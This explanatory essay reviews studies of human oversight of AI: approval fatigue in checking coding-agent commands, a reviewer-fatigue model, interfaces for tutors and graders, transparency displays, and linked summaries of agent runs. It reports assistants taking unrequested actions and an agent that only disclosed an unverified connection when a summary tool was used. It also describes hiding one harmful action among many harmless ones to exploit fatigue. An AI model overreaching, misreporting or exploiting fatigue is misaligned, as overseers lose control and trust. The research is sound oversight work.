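Anthropic had human testers check a coding agent's commands, according to a report by the website Hyrax. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic had a stake in this comparison because it was replacing routine approvals with the classifier. These percentages also don't measure how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

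The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue. But testers missed 83% of dangerous commands when they had only just started, which fatigue can't explain. They may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval requests. A request typically shows the command but not its effects. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, lets the agent run whatever that script contains. Automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid the constant requests, was a factor in 80 of the reports.

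Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, but only 3% of its single requests. People may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, they evidently don't approve everything, and a plan written in ordinary language gives them more to judge than a single command does.

People also approve unwanted actions before they have had time to get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, 34 people were given a plain description of each action and decided whether to approve it. Deciding on all 18 took them under two and a half minutes on average. Together they approved 96 of the 238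 unrequested actions, or 40%.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were away. Yan counted both actions as overreach because nobody had asked for them. The result still shows that a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was part of the task.

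Another 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Setting rules gave them less protection than deciding case by case, although they felt just as much in control. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but it suggests that a rule protects people only if it determines in advance whether an action is allowed.

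### Oversight as a limited budget

If each request for approval makes an overseer less attentive to the next, a system that asks more often may be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. The second sees more of what the agent does but is more likely to approve the one dangerous action. On this view, an overseer's attention is limited, and every needless request uses some of it up.

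Turan models the reviewer's reliability, the probability of stopping a dangerous action, as:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request, stops 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and stops only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A guard program gave each one a risk score, with a language model scoring the less obvious cases. The guard let actions below a chosen threshold go ahead and sent the others to the simulated reviewer. A low threshold sends nearly everything to the reviewer, who is soon exhausted, while a high one lets through actions that the guard has misjudged.

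| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer stops more of the dangerous actions when reviewing fewer actions overall. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh after the same 50 actions.

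These results come from scored data and an assumed fatigue curve, not from trials with people. Turan points out that the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula also leaves out rest breaks, so it can't show how quickly a reviewer would recover. The labels are uncertain too. Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. A language model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but an employer would need to settle such differences before training anyone to spot risky actions.

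The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. If Hyrax's figures are typical, a fresh reviewer stops about one dangerous command in six. Cutting the number of requests might then raise the hit rate from 5% to 17% at most. To do better, reviewers would need requests that show what a command will do, and enough practice with dangerous commands to recognise one.

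## Tutors reviewing an AI assistant's conversation logs

The interface, not training, should show reviewers what a command will do. A field study from October 2026 gives some idea of how much an interface can help people who review an AI's work every week as part of an ordinary job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months.

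The course had 159 students, who worked on weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. For instance, a tutor might object that a hint gave away too much of the solution. The original screen showed the conversation log next to a feedback form.

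Tutors reviewed conversations only after they had ended, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student. The lecturer also wanted to see how good the feedback was before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed nothing for the first two months. Eight tutors reading five conversations a week for 12 weeks would get through 480. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors had to skip most of them.

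One of the researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The team did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can show how the work felt and how it changed, but not whether the tutors caught more mistakes.

### What the tutors disliked

By the sixth week, the tutors found the reviews repetitive and didn't know what they were supposed to be aiming for or whether their feedback had any effect. One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors mentioned the reviews less and less in the weekly meetings. They did have plenty of freedom in how they worked, and the workload was manageable.

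Practice didn't make the tutors feel more competent. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's rating of their own mastery went up, and some went down. This is understandable, because they got little feedback on their reviews.

### Six changes to the interface

In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues introduced five new features and a change to the assistant itself. The tutors used all six for about three weeks.

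| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control it gave them |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to see | They liked the sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | They valued the comments but wanted more of them, sooner |
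| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They said little about it, but one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | It made interventions more direct, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Used the tutors' feedback to make explanations shorter and hints less revealing | The purpose of the task became clearer, but tutors wanted continuous changes |

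Users' workarounds are useful evidence of what an interface lacks. Some tutors used features in unintended ways. One wrote feedback for the AI in messages to students, because the messaging feature allowed comments on a specific answer, while the feedback form covered the whole conversation. Before the peer-sharing page existed, the tutors had also been sharing odd conversations through private channels.

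After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, the rating was based on three questions about whether tutors got information about their performance, got feedback from others, and had clear goals. A tutor with a new feedback inbox could truthfully give higher answers without being any better at spotting a bad hint.

Other ratings didn't match what the tutors said. The tutors praised the sense of community, yet all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing may have made the tutors notice how little contact the task still offered. It's hard to know whether that explanation is right, because the study had eight people and no comparison group, and exams were approaching.

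The conversation filter was popular, but a tool that tutors are comfortable using doesn't necessarily help them detect errors. Tutors used the filter to find the conversations that interested them most, which may not be the ones with the most errors. If the assistant tends to give wrong answers to short, dull questions, a tutor who filters for long conversations will miss those errors.

A course could keep the benefit of the filter by giving each tutor three random conversations each week and letting them choose the other two. Over 12 weeks, eight tutors would read 288 random conversations, enough to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three or four percentage points, provided they recognised the errors they saw.

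### What the interface couldn't supply

The tutors still had doubts at the end about whether their work mattered. An interface can show that feedback has changed the assistant only if somebody uses the feedback to change it, which happened once in three months.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and the opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but the teaching team or the provider has to decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, whoever reviews a conversation makes that decision.

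Training has the same problem, since a trainer can't give outcome feedback without a right answer. In a sensible first exercise, all eight tutors would judge the same 20 conversations, discuss where they differ, and write a rule for each kind of disagreement. Raw agreement figures can mislead, though, because two tutors who each flag a random 30% of conversations will agree 58% of the time.

Making the work more rewarding raises another difficulty. Several tutors valued what they learned from the reviews, such as how the assistant answered students. Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn from the system they oversee may become less able to judge it independently. For example, a tutor who adopts the assistant's way of explaining probability could also adopt its mistakes.

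### Grading the tests again

The six changes drew on earlier workshops by some of the same researchers, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. In 2025, they asked 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Two groups came from computer science and two from psychology. Each person got a printed sample solution and 82 answers, with the points OpenAI's o4-mini model had given each answer, and had 20 minutes to check the AI's grading.

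Most of the tutors started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. This was unworkable at about 15 seconds an answer, and they later called it inefficient. One tutor knew the job was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

Regrading is a reasonable way to check a single answer, because a grader who decides on a mark before looking at the AI's is less likely to be swayed by it. But at one minute per answer, a careful grader would get through only 20 of the 82. If the AI had misgraded eight, a random 20 would contain about two of them. The grader has to decide which 20 to check, and an instruction to check the AI's grading doesn't help with that.

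The participants thought of several ways to choose which answers to check, and each would tend to catch different errors. Checking students who narrowly failed finds marks that are too low, while checking full marks finds some that are too high. Some participants preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, but those qualities don't indicate where the errors are.

Feelings also affected the choice. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might wrongly fail and had a better experience. An overseer who prefers to look for wrongly failed students will be better at finding harsh marks than generous ones.

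Training should therefore begin by defining the job. Overseers need to know which outputs to check, how long to spend on each, what counts as an error, and whether to correct it or pass it on. People who used to do the task themselves probably need this most, because they already have a habit to fall back on.

The interface can then support the definition. Two groups designed a screen that had a button to finish the whole job but none to accept or reject each test, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to judge every answer. Dropping the accept-or-reject button might also avoid some of the approval fatigue that affects people who oversee coding agents. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them.

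These are only proposals. The researchers studied how participants approached the task and how they felt about it, not how many of the AI's errors they found. They also deliberately left the instructions open because they wanted participants to explore different approaches. Nobody has shown that a clearer brief would have stopped participants from regrading.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

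Controlled experiments provide better evidence about detection. Many test transparency, which in this research means showing what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, most of them on military tasks such as controlling drones.

The benefits depended on the task. In six experiments, people judged proposals from an automated system, such as which vehicle to send to defend a base. Several of these studies found that people made more accurate decisions when the system showed its reasoning. In one, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. Greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more of both, so this is good evidence that they became better at telling correct proposals from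 wrong ones.

Transparency had fairly positive results in five other experiments, in which people supervised automation and could step in. It had little clear benefit in the remaining six, in which people only watched, and this is discouraging for an overseer whose main job is to watch a screen.

The review also covers situation awareness, meaning how well people notice what is going on, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Nine of the experiments measured it, and each found either an improvement or no effect. Workload rose in only two experiments, so extra information doesn't necessarily overload people.

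The results may depend on how researchers measured awareness. In one experiment, researchers paused the simulation to question people and found that they knew more about the situation, even though they didn't rate their own awareness any higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may mainly capture confidence. An employer who judges a new display by asking overseers whether they like it could therefore miss a real improvement or see one that didn't happen.

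Experiments with licensed nuclear operators suggest that where information is displayed matters. In the first two experiments, the displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment, among other additions. These displays helped operators detect deviations in the plant and respond to them faster. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant. Operators with separate displays of the agent's current step, alerts and past actions detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information than operators without them.

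The separate displays may have drawn attention to the agent and away from the plant. The housing clerk could make the same mistake by following the activity log closely and never opening a payslip. The agent was also more complex in the third experiment, so the layout may not be the only cause.

These findings call for some caution. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The review includes research published up to the start of 2021, so it does not cover today's language models.

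### Army pilots with and without an extra panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots managed four tasks at once in a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, and an automated system took over some of the tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high.

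Each pilot completed four ten-minute blocks. In two of them, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, and let the pilot adjust some of its settings. In the other two, pilots saw only a row of switches for the automation. The experiment also varied who decided on a handover. Either the system suggested one and the pilot chose, or the system took and returned control automatically.

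The table averages the results for the two kinds of handover. The scores for understanding and anticipation come from questions that appeared when the simulation froze, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Responding to warning lights | 65% | 67% |
| Anticipating what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
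| Understanding the situation | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 |

On these figures, the transparent display was better for multitasking, warning lights and anticipation, and worse only for understanding. Those four differences were statistically significant.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload and harmed multitasking, monitoring and anticipation. They recommend opaque displays for demanding flights, and transparent ones for training or on request. Their averages contradict most of this. They recorded the performance scores with a minus sign so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may explain some of the confusion. But the anticipation scores, which have no minus sign, favour the transparent display by more than two to one. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study is a poor reason to hide information from pilots.

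It also provides little evidence about oversight, because it didn't test whether pilots noticed the automation's errors. For one of the questions about anticipation, pilots had to say how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload. A pilot could get better at estimating this without getting better at spotting faults.

The type of handover had a clearer effect. Pilots who handed over tasks themselves scored 0.84 for understanding, compared with 0.64 when the system took over by itself. They also looked less at the tasks they had handed over, with fuel management's share of viewing time falling from about 26% to 13%. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task, so the pilots may have been complacent. We can't tell without a record of which errors they noticed.

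### Pointing to a decision or giving the answer

A display can also tell people when to pay attention. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. They also played some games without help.

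Players did better with either signal than with no help. Showing them the move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. When the AI only said that a decision was important, players improved less on that move, but their later moves also improved. The researchers think these players stayed engaged, while those who were shown the move stopped thinking ahead and ended up in a position they didn't understand.

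Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of knowing the best move just from learning that the moment was critical, while weaker players got less. A signal to look at something is most useful to someone who can work out what is wrong with it.

Chess is a favourable setting for such signals. The AI was extremely accurate, so players could take every signal seriously, and they were making their own moves, not checking somebody else's. An overseer's alerts will include false alarms and miss some faults, and a person who gets used to alerts may stop looking for faults when there is no alert. Poulidis and colleagues point out that telling people what to do can be better than signalling when there is no time to think, as when two aircraft are about to collide.

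### Summaries of long agent runs

When an AI agent works for hours, something has to select what the overseer sees, and the agent's own account may leave out the very decision that matters. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a way of linking each item in a summary to the original record. It works in four steps:

1. A program divides the agent's record into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its result, and notes where each came from.
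2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. Each consists of a request, what the agent did about it, and how it responded.
3. It groups related behaviours by task and links the groups, so that a reader can follow the work over time.
4. A language model, which they call the monitor, reads this arrangement and chooses the decisions that the user should verify, with links to the evidence.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and involve no language model, so no model can invent the evidence. The fourth step depends on the monitor's judgement.

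Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on 300 software examples. A hundred came from real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made, and the monitor had to find that decision. With the original record, the models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in about 51% of sessions on average. With the linked arrangement, the average rose to 56%, and the best two models reached 61%.

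In another hundred examples, the researchers had changed what the code did without making any existing test fail, much like the silent defects that programmers missed. With the new method, GPT-5.6 Sol got better at locating the changes (its score rose from 0.46 to 0.67) but no better at explaining them (its score stayed at 0.60).

The summaries were least reliable for long records, where an overseer would depend on them most. For three of the models, the average share of real sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest. The method raised the share for the longest third to 53%.

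In five further cases, Sun and colleagues built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, Codex had tested a connection to an outside service using stored replies, without contacting the service. It told the user that the connection was unverified only when the method was in place. These cases are encouraging, but there are only five, and the main experiments scored the monitors, not the people who would read their summaries.

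An overseer who reads only the summary can't catch anything it leaves out. If the monitor points to the right evidence in 61% of cases and the overseer recognises 90% of the problems shown, together they will catch about 55% of problems. Training the overseer to recognise every problem shown would raise this only to 61%. The links to the original record let an overseer check what the summary includes, but they don't point to what is missing.

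An overseer could remedy this by picking a few of the actions that the summary omits at random each day and reading the full record of each. If 60 of these records contain no problem, the true rate of problems among the omitted actions is probably below 5%. This would take up some of the time the summary was supposed to save, and the overseer would need to recognise problems without the summary's help.

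### Testing overseers without the display

A good display can replace some training. When people judged proposals, seeing the system's reasoning often improved their decisions, even though most were not experts. The display gave them information they would otherwise have had to remember or work out. A display seems to work best when the decision is well defined and the evidence is next to it.

Other displays are useful only with training. Weaker chess players gained less from learning that a moment was critical, and a clerk who sees a flag on a photographed payslip still has to know what to look for. Practice on the display itself may also help people keep their skill, as it did for the plant trainees whose display reflected a diagnostic strategy.

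A display can also hide a lack of training. For example, two clerks might use a display that flags 80% of faults. Both catch 90% of the flagged faults, but the first catches 60% of the unflagged ones and the second only 5%. Overall, the first catches 84% of faults and the second 73%. If the employer tests them only on faults that the display flags, they will look equally good.

To tell them apart, the employer has to include faults that the display misses, or switch the display off for part of the test. The chess results suggest doing this straight after a run of cases with help, because that is when players who had been given the answers did worse. If the second clerk's score drops sharply, the employer knows that the clerk has learned to follow the display but still needs to learn how to find a fault.
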